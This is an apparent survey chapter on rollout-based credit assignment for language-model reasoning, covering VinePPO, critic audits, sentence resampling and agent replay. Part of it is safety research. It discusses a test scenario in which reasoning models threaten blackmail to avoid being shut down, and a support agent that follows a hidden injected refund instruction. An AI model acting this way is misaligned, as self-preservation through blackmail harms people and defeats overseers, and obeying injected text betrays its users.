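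Branching off from a run was used to train policies before it was applied to language models. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and other policies to play Atari games. One version of their algorithm, the *vine* method, first runs the policy to produce a few "trunk" trajectories and selects some states along them. From each selected state, it tries several actions and follows each with a short rollout.

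The vine method gives a much less noisy estimate than using each trajectory only once, for the same number of sampled action values. Schulman and colleagues reduced the noise further by using the same random numbers in all the rollouts from a state. But the method has to return the system to a particular earlier state, which is typically possible only in a simulator.

This restriction does not seem to apply to written reasoning. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that when a language model writes a solution without tools, the state is simply the text so far. One can return to an earlier state by giving the model the text up to that point as a new prompt, which is known as *re-feeding*. Zhang's survey adds that re-feeding is not equivalent to resuming the model's exact internal state, and for an agent with tools it does not reset files or databases.

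Their method, VinePPO, modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The ordinary version calculates advantages from the predictions of a *value network*, or critic, a second model that learns during training to predict the final score from the text so far. VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with V̂, the average score of K rollouts:

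Â(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

In this formula, sₜ is the text before step t and aₜ is the step. The discount factor γ is 1 in their experiments, and the immediate reward r is 0 until the solution is finished, so the advantage of every step before the last is the difference between two rollout averages. All tokens in a step share one advantage, which saves rollouts. The trainer uses the rollouts only to estimate values and does not reinforce the text in them.

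In one of their examples, the method picks out the sentence where a solution goes wrong. The problem defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The solver needs the x for which f(x) equals 4, but the model proposes to calculate f(4). That sentence gets an advantage of −0.6, and the rest of the solution, which carries the mistake through to a wrong answer, gets 0.

In another example, a simple exercise with fractions, one line gets an advantage of −0.3 and the next gets +0.4, although neither contains an error or an insight. The average of the rollouts started between the two lines is added in the first advantage and subtracted in the second, so noise from an unlucky set of rollouts there would produce this pattern. With nine rollouts per point, the standard error of an advantage can be as large as 0.24.

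### Accuracy and training time

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, training each model separately on GSM8K and MATH. They tuned the settings for ordinary PPO and reused them for VinePPO, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods. Its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. At the same training accuracy, it also had higher test accuracy than the other methods, which suggests it learned more from each problem it had mastered.

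The number of rollouts per state, K, was 9 by default. With the smaller model, the team also tried 1 and 3. Training worked even with K = 1, but accuracy improved with each increase. Larger values of K slowed each training step but shortened the total time, because less noisy advantages made each step more useful.

| Model on MATH | Average PPO step | Average VinePPO step | Steps to match PPO's best | Time to match PPO's best |
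|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent: taking 2.8 times fewer steps, each 1.87 times as long, cuts total training time by a factor of about 1.5. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.9 rather than the reported 3.0, so average step times do not fully explain the gain. VinePPO also saves memory because it does not need a value network, which takes up 112 GB with its training state for a 7-billion-parameter model.

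### An audit of PPO's value network

To find out why VinePPO did better, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's predictions and VinePPO's nine-rollout estimates with a more precise estimate of each reasoning step's value. They took DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems from different stages of training, ran 256 rollouts from each step and treated the average score as the true value. The standard error of that average is at most about 0.03.

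The critic's predictions were strongly biased, often high for states from which the model almost never succeeded and low for states from which it usually succeeded. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65% during training. VinePPO's share stayed between 70% and 90% throughout.

An average of nine scores can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high share of estimates within 0.05 of the true value therefore implies that most of the states had true values near 0 or 1, where nine rollouts nearly always agree. The critic did badly even though most of the states were this easy to estimate.

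The VinePPO paper also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. It sampled five next steps from one shared state and checked how often the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest true value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better than that for most of training. VinePPO's own estimates picked the best step with high accuracy throughout. This result is the more damaging one for credit assignment, because a critic with a constant bias could still rank steps correctly.

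The critic's error also grew over the course of a solution, while the error of the rollout estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, whereas later steps are more varied. Rollouts become more accurate because the outcome is less uncertain once more of the solution is written.

The usual diagnostics did not reveal this. *Explained variance*, the standard measure of a critic's quality, is the share of the variation in values that the critic's predictions account for. Here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It was probably high because problems differ greatly in difficulty. A critic can score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it is poor at distinguishing the better of two steps in the same solution.

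VinePPO's estimates and the audit's reference values are both averages of rollouts from the same policy, so they differ only by chance. This gives VinePPO an advantage in the audit, but it does not weaken the finding about the critic, whose task is to predict the same quantity that the 256 rollouts estimate.

### Rollouts, critics and group averages in 2026

An October 2026 audit in *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a newer model. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, placed nine measuring points along each solution, and ran 128 rollouts from each point. They checked whether PPO's critic correctly predicted if the value would rise or fall from one point to the next. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. When the model wrongly claimed in one solution that an equation had only one answer, the rollout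 estimate fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose slightly.

Some of these disagreements are unavoidable because when the value hardly changes, the sign of the measured change is mostly noise. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a version of the test with the policy held fixed, using only changes that were distinguishable from noise. The standard critic still scored about 51%.

TPPO improves the critic without using rollouts in training. By Bayes' rule, if the final score is 0 or 1, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in successful continuations divided by its probability in failed ones. In the earlier tool example, the odds before the choice are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The agent picks tool A in 86% of successful runs and 40% of failed runs, a ratio of 2.15. The odds after picking A are then 1.86 × 2.15, or about 4, which matches the known success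 rate of 80%. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions, so TPPO's critic outputs one increment per token and adds them up instead of predicting each value afresh.

| Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

Better credit for individual steps may explain only part of these large gains. In the test with a fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, just two percentage points more than a standard critic with the same loss function. It also estimated values more accurately, which matters because PPO can calculate a token's advantage as the final score minus the value predicted before that token.

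The near tie between GRPO and ordinary PPO fits an explanation that Kazemnejad and colleagues had already proposed. If the PPO critic's estimates barely distinguish one step from another, removing the critic does little harm, and a method that treats all steps alike can perform about as well. GRPO replaces the critic with a group average, which is itself a kind of rollout estimate, but only of the value at the very start of the task.

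Recent papers thus tend to use rollouts to check other estimates, but avoid them in training because of the computation they require. The paper on RREDCoT, the reward-redistribution method described earlier, does the same. The argument against training with rollouts is based more on computation than on results, since TPPO was compared with GRPO, PPO and two other methods with critics, but not with VinePPO. Returning to an earlier step can also require much more than re-feeding the text in agent and mixed settings, which account for 31 of the 56 credit-assignment methods that Zhang counts up to July 2026.

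## Resampling sentences in reasoning traces

When a run consists only of written reasoning, an investigator can return to any point in it by feeding the model the text up to that point. The investigator can then search the trace piece by piece for places where the likely answer changes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-3.5, one token at a time. They first had the model write one response to a question. At each token of that response, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the continuations by their probability to get the distribution of final answers at that point.

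In many responses, this distribution barely moved for a long stretch and then changed abruptly. For one question, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token. There the model began to write "Mia Sara" (an actress born on the same day in 1967), and the distribution collapsed onto the wrong name. Other turning points looked trivial, such as an opening bracket in a sum about electricity use. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flip puzzle. These shares are rough because each task had only about 30 questions, and they describe an old model. The method used about a million tokens per response, and reasoning models write far longer traces.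 Later studies altered whole sentences or paragraphs.

### Forced answers and redrawn sentences

*Thought Anchors* applied resampling to individual sentences, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its larger R1 model. To find questions with uncertain outcomes, the team ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, giving 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of average length needs about 14,000 rollouts. The analysis covers only sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agree on the answer. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight kinds, including planning, computation, fact retrieval and "uncertainty management", which covers doubts and backtracking.

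The team compared two measures of importance. For *forced-answer importance*, they interrupted the trace and appended a phrase that made the model state its final answer at once. They did this 100 times at each position and measured how far the distribution of answers moved from just before a sentence to just after it. For *counterfactual importance*, they let the model finish its reasoning and compared rollouts that kept the sentence with rollouts that redrew it. A *semantic filter* discarded the redraws that resembled the original. The score is a *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

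importance = Σ p′(a) × ln( p′(a) / p(a) ), summed over all answers a

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a when the sentence is kept, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With only one possible wrong answer, the score is 0.34 if keeping the sentence raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 70%.

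A sentence that lowers the share from 70% to 30% also scores 0.34. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticize the measure because it ignores direction and because shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Suppose half of the rollouts are correct with or without the sentence, but keeping it changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The score is then 0.42, higher than for the sentence that raised accuracy by 40 points. Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, which shows whether a step helped or hurt.

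### Why plans outrank calculations

Computation sentences ranked highest on forced-answer importance, but planning and uncertainty-management sentences scored higher than computation and fact-retrieval sentences on counterfactual importance. The counterfactual ranking also held when the team repeated the rollouts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems.

One of the traces shows how both rankings can be right. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model proposes to convert the number to decimal and work out the bit count from that. It carries out the conversion over the next 20 sentences and reaches "19 bits" in sentence 41.

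At sentence 13, the model has a plan but no result. If it must answer immediately, it can only use its earlier reasoning, so forced answers don't show the plan's effect. They change after the model writes out the calculation, so the effect is attributed to the calculation instead. Full rollouts give the model time to carry out the plan. Their accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The plan makes the later multiplication of 6 by 65,536 likely. Even if the model writes something else at that point, it can still do the multiplication a sentence later.

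Forced-answer importance therefore shows when the information needed for the answer appears in the text, while counterfactual importance shows when the reasoning becomes likely to take the course it does. Counterfactual importance is closer to a step effect because the model continues as it normally would.

### What counts as a different sentence

The semantic filter converts the original and redrawn sentences into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A redraw counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8. This cut-off is the median similarity across all such pairs in the data, so about half of the redraws count as different by construction, even if the model nearly always rephrased the same thought.

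For sentence 13, *Thought Anchors* lists five redraws, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two begins "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", the plan it was supposed to replace. Two of five alternatives succeed if the filter keeps this redraw, and one of four if the filter discards it. A single misclassified sentence matters less with 100 redraws, but adding redraws does not remove a systematic error in the filter.

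The filter may work worst on arithmetic. The most damaging alternative to a correct multiplication is probably the same multiplication with a wrong digit in the result. An embedding is likely to place those two sentences very close together, so the filter would discard the redraws that could show why the calculation mattered. This could understate the importance of computation sentences.

Computation sentences also produced fewer dissimilar redraws than plans or doubts did, so their scores rest on less data. *Thought Anchors* warns that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten dissimilar redraws, and Du and colleagues raise the same objection for steps the model takes almost every time. However, small samples tend to raise KL estimates, so they do not explain why computation sentences rank low.

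### Agreement with attention

Rollouts can also show which later sentences depend on an earlier one. *Thought Anchors* measures this as the probability that a sentence similar to the later one appears when the earlier one is kept, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces it. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later decision to recheck each step by 0.32.

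The team compared these links with two measures taken from inside the model. *Attention heads* are components that determine how strongly each token uses information from earlier ones, and some, which the paper calls *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on later sentences in the rollouts, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. For the second measure, the team blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. These changes correlated with the rollout measure at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

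*Thought Anchors* considers these correlations substantial because the measures are noisy and capture different things. The correlations are consistent across traces, so they are unlikely to be pure coincidence. But a correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, so attention cannot replace rollouts. Both correlations concern influence on later sentences, so neither tests the claim about which sentences change the final answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head measure to a 7-billion-parameter relative of the same model and found that many of the high-scoring sentences were planning or self-reflective. This supports the attention result but doesn't test the rollout result.

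Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure effects without rollouts. Their method deletes one unit of a trace at a time, keeps the later text fixed and recalculates its probability, which takes roughly one model pass per unit. On GSM8K, its attributions matched the model's behaviour up to 15–30% better, by their measure, than those of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. The method estimates a direct effect on the recorded text, so it can explain why the model wrote a particular sentence but can't show whether the run would have ended differently without an earlier one.

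### Content that returns

Filtering checks only the redrawn sentence, so it misses cases where the deleted idea comes back later in the same rollout. If the model drops "convert to decimal" at sentence 13 but writes it at sentence 16, the rollout will probably succeed, and sentence 13 will look unimportant. *Thought Branches*, an ICLR 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, introduced two measures to deal with this.

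The first measure is *resilience*, the number of times an investigator has to remove an idea before it stops reappearing. The procedure resamples the sentence, lets the model continue, and searches the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is similar enough, the procedure resamples from that point and repeats the search. The second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, is the same KL divergence as before, but computed only over rollouts in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence appears later.

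The main application is a scenario that researchers at Anthropic designed to test for harmful behaviour. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that the new technology chief will erase it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, the largest with more than 200 billion parameters, *Thought Branches* collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model classified the outcomes, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

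Sentences about self-preservation had little measured effect on the outcome, although many of these traces contain ones such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might take as the motive. They had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. The labelling rules counted a plan as self-preservation if it emphasized survival, which, if anything, should have raised the self-preservation score.

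However, the evidence that kinds of sentence differ depends on whether the new measure, counterfactual++, is sound. On ordinary counterfactual importance, all kinds scored about the same, and *Thought Branches* says that this result doesn't allow conclusions about which sentences drive blackmail.

### Selecting rollouts by what happens later

The original filter depends only on the redrawn sentence. It changes the reference distribution, but an investigator is free to choose that distribution, so the comparison remains fair. Counterfactual++ also selects on the text that follows, which may reflect the rollout's eventual outcome, so it can create an apparent effect where there is none.

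Suppose a sentence about survival has no influence at all, and 60% of rollouts end in blackmail whether it stays or not. Models that are about to blackmail someone are likely to justify themselves, so suppose similar content returns in 80% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 redraws:

| | Blackmail | No blackmail | Share with blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All redraws | 60 | 40 | 60% |
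| Content returns | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Content never returns | 12 | 32 | 27% |

Counterfactual++ compares the 27% in the last row with the 60% among rollouts that keep the sentence, so the harmless sentence appears to add 33 percentage points. The KL score for this comparison is 0.22.

The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose keeping the sentence raises the blackmail rate from 40% to 60%, and rollouts that end peacefully often mention survival again in order to dismiss it. Suppose also that in 100 redraws, the content returns in 4 of the 40 that end in blackmail and 36 of the 60 that don't. Discarding those redraws leaves 60, of which 36 end in blackmail. That is 60%, the same rate as with the sentence kept, so the measured effect is zero.

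The first error especially affects plans. If a sentence contains a plan to threaten the technology chief by email, a rollout that never contains anything similar can hardly end in a threatening email. Removing every trace of the plan therefore nearly rules out the outcome, so planning scores high partly because of how the score is defined. Length may also matter, because an idea has more chances to return in a longer rollout.

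Redrawing each sentence that brings the idea back as soon as it appears, while keeping everything before it, avoids this bias. This measures the outcome under a policy that cannot state the idea, which is well defined but different from the effect of one sentence. In the first example, it would correctly give 60%. The resilience procedure works much like this, and *Thought Branches* draws on it for the counterfactual++ rollouts, so the actual bias may be smaller than the formula suggests. Rollouts that never lose the idea would still drop out.

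Some evidence for the finding about self-preservation avoids the problem of selecting on later text. The team inserted sentences about self-preservation into the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

### Sentences from the model and sentences from elsewhere

Inserted text that the model would not have written may not affect it in the usual way. *Thought Branches* tested this by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. These were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different trace by the same model. The team compared them with sentences that the model produced itself at that point. To get these, the team resampled many times and kept the samples with the intended meaning.

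The inserted sentences changed the blackmail rate little on average. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions and in a related whistleblowing scenario. The difference was smaller in the text right around the insertion. In the blackmail traces, the model ignored 11% of its own sentences and 25–28% of the others, but its own sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often (67%, compared with 62–65%).

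In mathematics, the local results partly reversed. The model ignored 32% of its own sentences and 9% of the handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences changed the plan 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the model's own. *Thought Branches* suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

How well the inserted sentence fits its context may also explain part of the original result. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, while a redraw such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the sentence before it, so the two differ in content as well as in origin. A weak response to generic inserted text therefore doesn't seem to show that the reasoning at that point was unimportant. Redraws avoid this problem, but they can't be used to test an idea that the model never produces at that point.

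### Hints that the trace does not mention

A reasoning trace may leave out something that influenced the answer. To study this, *Thought Branches* gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. It used 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least ten percentage points, and for each picked a trace that ended in B without mentioning the professor.

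They then moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, running 100 rollouts from the first sentence, then 100 from the first two, and so on to the end of the trace. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. *Thought Branches* describes this as "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to double-check.

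The transplants show that the text alone can bias the model, since it continues towards B when the prompt contains no hint. The rise in B's probability is weaker evidence about the hint, because any trace that ends in B will tend to make B more likely as more of it enters the prompt. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise to expect anyway.

Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a seemingly opposite result. They asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 15% with a hint. In one example, the model was nearly certain to give its final answer from the first step, so later steps could add little. The two results are compatible because the hint, when present, largely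 settles the answer in advance. Once it is removed, only the biased sentences can push the model toward that answer, so their influence can be measured.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate, whose name suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. The team collected 500 traces for each résumé and name, ran one rollout from each sentence and averaged over groups of similar sentences, instead of running 100 rollouts per sentence in a few traces. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of yes decisions by 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already led to that answer. Sentences with more favourable or unfavourable effects appeared at somewhat different rates for Black women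 and White men (r = 0.25), in line with the known bias in the decisions.

### A partial replication in 2026

Du and colleagues ran a much larger main experiment than *Thought Anchors* did. They used three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and collected 1,800 responses from each to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested the smallest model with thinking mode on. They treated each paragraph as a step and ran 50 rollouts from each step. A step counted as *consequential* if it changed the probability of the response's own final answer by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence.

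Such steps were rare. They made up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model without thinking mode, and less with thinking mode. In one geometry solution, a paragraph that suggested an error in the problem set-up changed nothing. A later paragraph with almost the same wording suggested an error in the coordinates of point A, identified a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

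The results agree with *Thought Anchors* on uncertainty management, which was among the kinds of step most often consequential in correct responses. They disagree on computation, which also ranked at the top in the thinking model's correct responses. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential, although such sentences had the lowest counterfactual importance in *Thought Anchors*.

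Several differences in method could account for this. A paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows from it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters probably makes more arithmetic slips than one with 14 billion, so its answer depends more on each calculation. Du and colleagues also kept all redraws, including those that differ from the original by only a digit. They counted steps above a threshold, whereas *Thought Anchors* averaged scores, and a few extreme sentences can dominate an average. Plans may therefore matter more than calculations only for some models and measures.

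Reading the trace was a poor substitute for running the rollouts. Du and colleagues trained models to identify the consequential steps from the text and scored their rankings by average precision, where guessing gives about 0.02. The models scored 0.28–0.30 on incorrect responses, where the realistic maximum was about 0.6, and at most 0.10 on correct responses, where it was between 0.51 and 0.64.

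### Sentences with no measured effect

Even if only about one step in fifty has a clear effect, the answer may still depend on the others, because a step that the model nearly always takes has almost no advantage, however much depends on it. In an example from Du and colleagues, a strong model evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and gets the right answer from any point, although a different intermediate result could have made the answer wrong.

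The same caution applies to whole traces. With thinking mode on, the correct answer was likely from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, up from 24% without it. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every rollout from the first step contains the full written reasoning, so a high value there shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, not that it could do so without writing. Forced answers are better suited to testing whether it could, despite their faults.

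A sentence can also report something the model computes whether or not it writes it down. In the blackmail scenario, deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the 5 p.m. shutdown in the prompt. The model could respond to that threat through its internal activations and mention survival only in passing. The sentence would then have no effect, even though it described the cause correctly. *Thought Branches* therefore calls its result a null finding, not definitive evidence about self-preservation. Testing the threat itself would require changing the emails or intervening on the activations, which Wei and colleagues treat as a separate level of causation from the distribution of traces.

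## Re-running agents from an altered action, observation or message

The model writes every sentence of a reasoning trace, but an agent's run also contains text from elsewhere, such as command outputs, search results and messages from other agents. This gives an investigator more to alter. In the date bug example, they could change the command that opens the old file, the file contents it returns, the earlier search results, or the model that reads them.

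### Five operations on a turn

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, has five operations, one for each kind of change. In its terms, a turn consists of the context the model reads, the action it chooses and the observation the tool returns. After any operation, the agent makes all later decisions afresh. The last column of the table below applies each operation to the customer-support agent that reads a hidden instruction to issue a full refund.

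| Operation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same policy draws the action again | The agent decides again whether to refund |
| Action | The investigator sets the action | The agent passes the case to a human |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool's result | The order record shows an earlier refund |
| Context | The investigator edits the history | The hidden instruction disappears from the message |
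| Policy | Another model takes over from this turn | A different model handles the request |

Unlike the redraw and the chosen replacement, the next two operations change what the agent reads and leave the decision to it. They can measure effects that redrawing misses. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 95% of runs when a message contains a hidden instruction, and in 2% when it doesn't. Redrawing the decision in a run that issued the refund lowers the refund rate by only five points, from 100% to 95%, because the agent reads the same message each time. Deleting the instruction lowers the rate by 93 points, from 95% to 2%.

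Swapping the model is harder to interpret because it changes both the step and the continuation, as redraws by a newer model do. Switching back to the original model after one step would separate the two effects.

The altered action can also be a thought. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. In one case, the new step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer was almost the same as before. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is largely for show, but also observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it, which arguably means it was using its reasoning. The preprint doesn't describe repeated runs or a re-run without the alteration. It reports unchanged answers in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases. Those percentages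 would require at least 35 traces, but the preprint mentions only 30 audited traces. It therefore illustrates the method but doesn't provide a usable estimate.

### A failure that needs two steps

Shah tested the software on small artificial processes with a known cause. In one of them, a run fails only if the first and second steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. Shah's formula for the total effect, 1 − q² = 0.91, implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability q = 0.3 when redrawn. The chance of failure then depends on which steps the investigator holds at their recorded, bad actions:

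| Steps held at the recorded action | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Comparing each redraw with the recorded failure overstates the steps' combined effect. Redrawing the first step, which also redraws the second, lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91.

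Shah's remedy is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. To calculate it, Shah adds the steps to the held set one at a time, measures how much each one raises the chance of failure, and averages the increases over all possible orders. The first step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes before the second and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes after, which averages to 0.455. By symmetry, the second step gets the same value. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third.

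The estimated shares summed to 0.909, close to 0.91, but this is a weak check because the intermediate values cancel in every order. The even split is more informative. Running rollouts in both branches, as in the basic procedure, would also give effects that sum to 0.91, but with 0.21 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. That division follows the order of events, in which the second mistake turned a risky position into a lost one. The Shapley value ignores the order and splits the effect evenly between the mistakes, which may be more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

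However, it requires holding a later step fixed while redrawing an earlier one. This is harmless in an artificial process with independent steps. In a real run, the agent might look up a different order after the redraw, and the held step would then refund an order the agent had never looked up. The number of possible sets of held steps also doubles with each added step, reaching 4,096 for the twelve steps of the date bug, so Shah samples random orderings of the steps.

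*Causal Agent Replay* is a small single-author preprint, and its demonstrations use mocked tools that return reproducible results. It repeats every intervention and reports intervals, but its single-step estimates use the recorded outcome as the baseline instead of an unaltered re-run. The validation shows the estimators are correct on three-step processes, but not how well they work on real agents.

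When either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, correcting one leaves the other in place, so no single change rescues the run. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore tests sets of up to two changed events and looks for *minimal repairs*, which rescue the run and contain no unnecessary change. An exhaustive search of a twelve-event run would test 78 such sets, before repeating any of them.

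### Deleting one retrieved document

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, altered observations on a much larger scale. Search systems usually rate a document by how well it helps answer the question on its own. An agent that searches several times may also need documents that only tell it what to search for next. In one of their examples, the agent must find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returns a passage that gives her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage can't answer the question, but the agent needs the name for its next search.

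They tested how common this is with an agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. It could search Wikipedia up to four times per question and saw up to ten documents per search. For each document the agent saw, they deleted it from the results of that search, kept everything before it, and let the agent continue. They then compared the new run with the original on the quality of the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The sum of these three measures, after rescaling, is the document's *counterfactual trajectory utility*. Its neutral point is 1.4, and a higher value means the deletion made things worse on balance.

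They compared this with the document's ordinary usefulness, which is how much it improved the answer of a model that saw only the question and that document. Across 23,322 deletions, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026. The underlying counts show the same thing more directly:

| Document's ordinary score | Deletions | Share in which the deletion hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the answer on its own | 770 | 34.0% |
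| Did not | 22,552 | 36.9% |

The ordinary score was a poor measure because the model that saw a single document almost never answered correctly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the search system's own ranking scores, keeping the 9,600 cases in which its two scores agreed. Deleting a highly ranked document hurt in 36.7% of cases and deleting a low-ranked one hurt in 37.3%, so this comparison also found no useful relationship.

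The paper's more striking claim is that about 36% of the documents were "bridge" documents, which the agent needed although they looked useless on their own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this follows almost entirely from the lack of correlation between the two measures. Deletion hurt in 36.85% of cases, and 96.7% of documents had a low ordinary score, so 35.6% of documents would fall in this category if the measures were unrelated. The observed figure was 35.7%.

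It is also unclear how many of the harmful deletions removed a document the agent needed. The study describes one replay per deletion and no control. It set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated runs more alike, but deleting even an irrelevant paragraph changes the prompt and may lead the model to run a different search. The data seem consistent with such instability. The typical deletion changed nothing, but the effects on answer quality varied widely (standard deviation 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1). On average, deletions made the answers very slightly better. This would be surprising if the agent needed a third of the documents and the rest were neutral, although some deleted documents may have been distracting.

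A useful control would be to shuffle the ten documents without deleting any and count how often the run gets worse. Without that control, the data do not support the claim that a third of the documents were essential. The lack of correlation is better supported, since 770 useful-looking documents should be enough to reveal a large difference. Deleting some of them may have had no effect because another document contained the same fact, and deleting one document at a time can't detect this overlap.

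Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain bridge documents by the names they supply. Names concentrated in relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. This is an association in the logs, since nobody removed the names and re-ran the agent. The researchers also made a more specific prediction, that the reused names would come mainly from bridge documents. It held in one comparison of a 300-question pilot but reversed in the full sample, so they call the result inconclusive.

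### Alternative messages in a team

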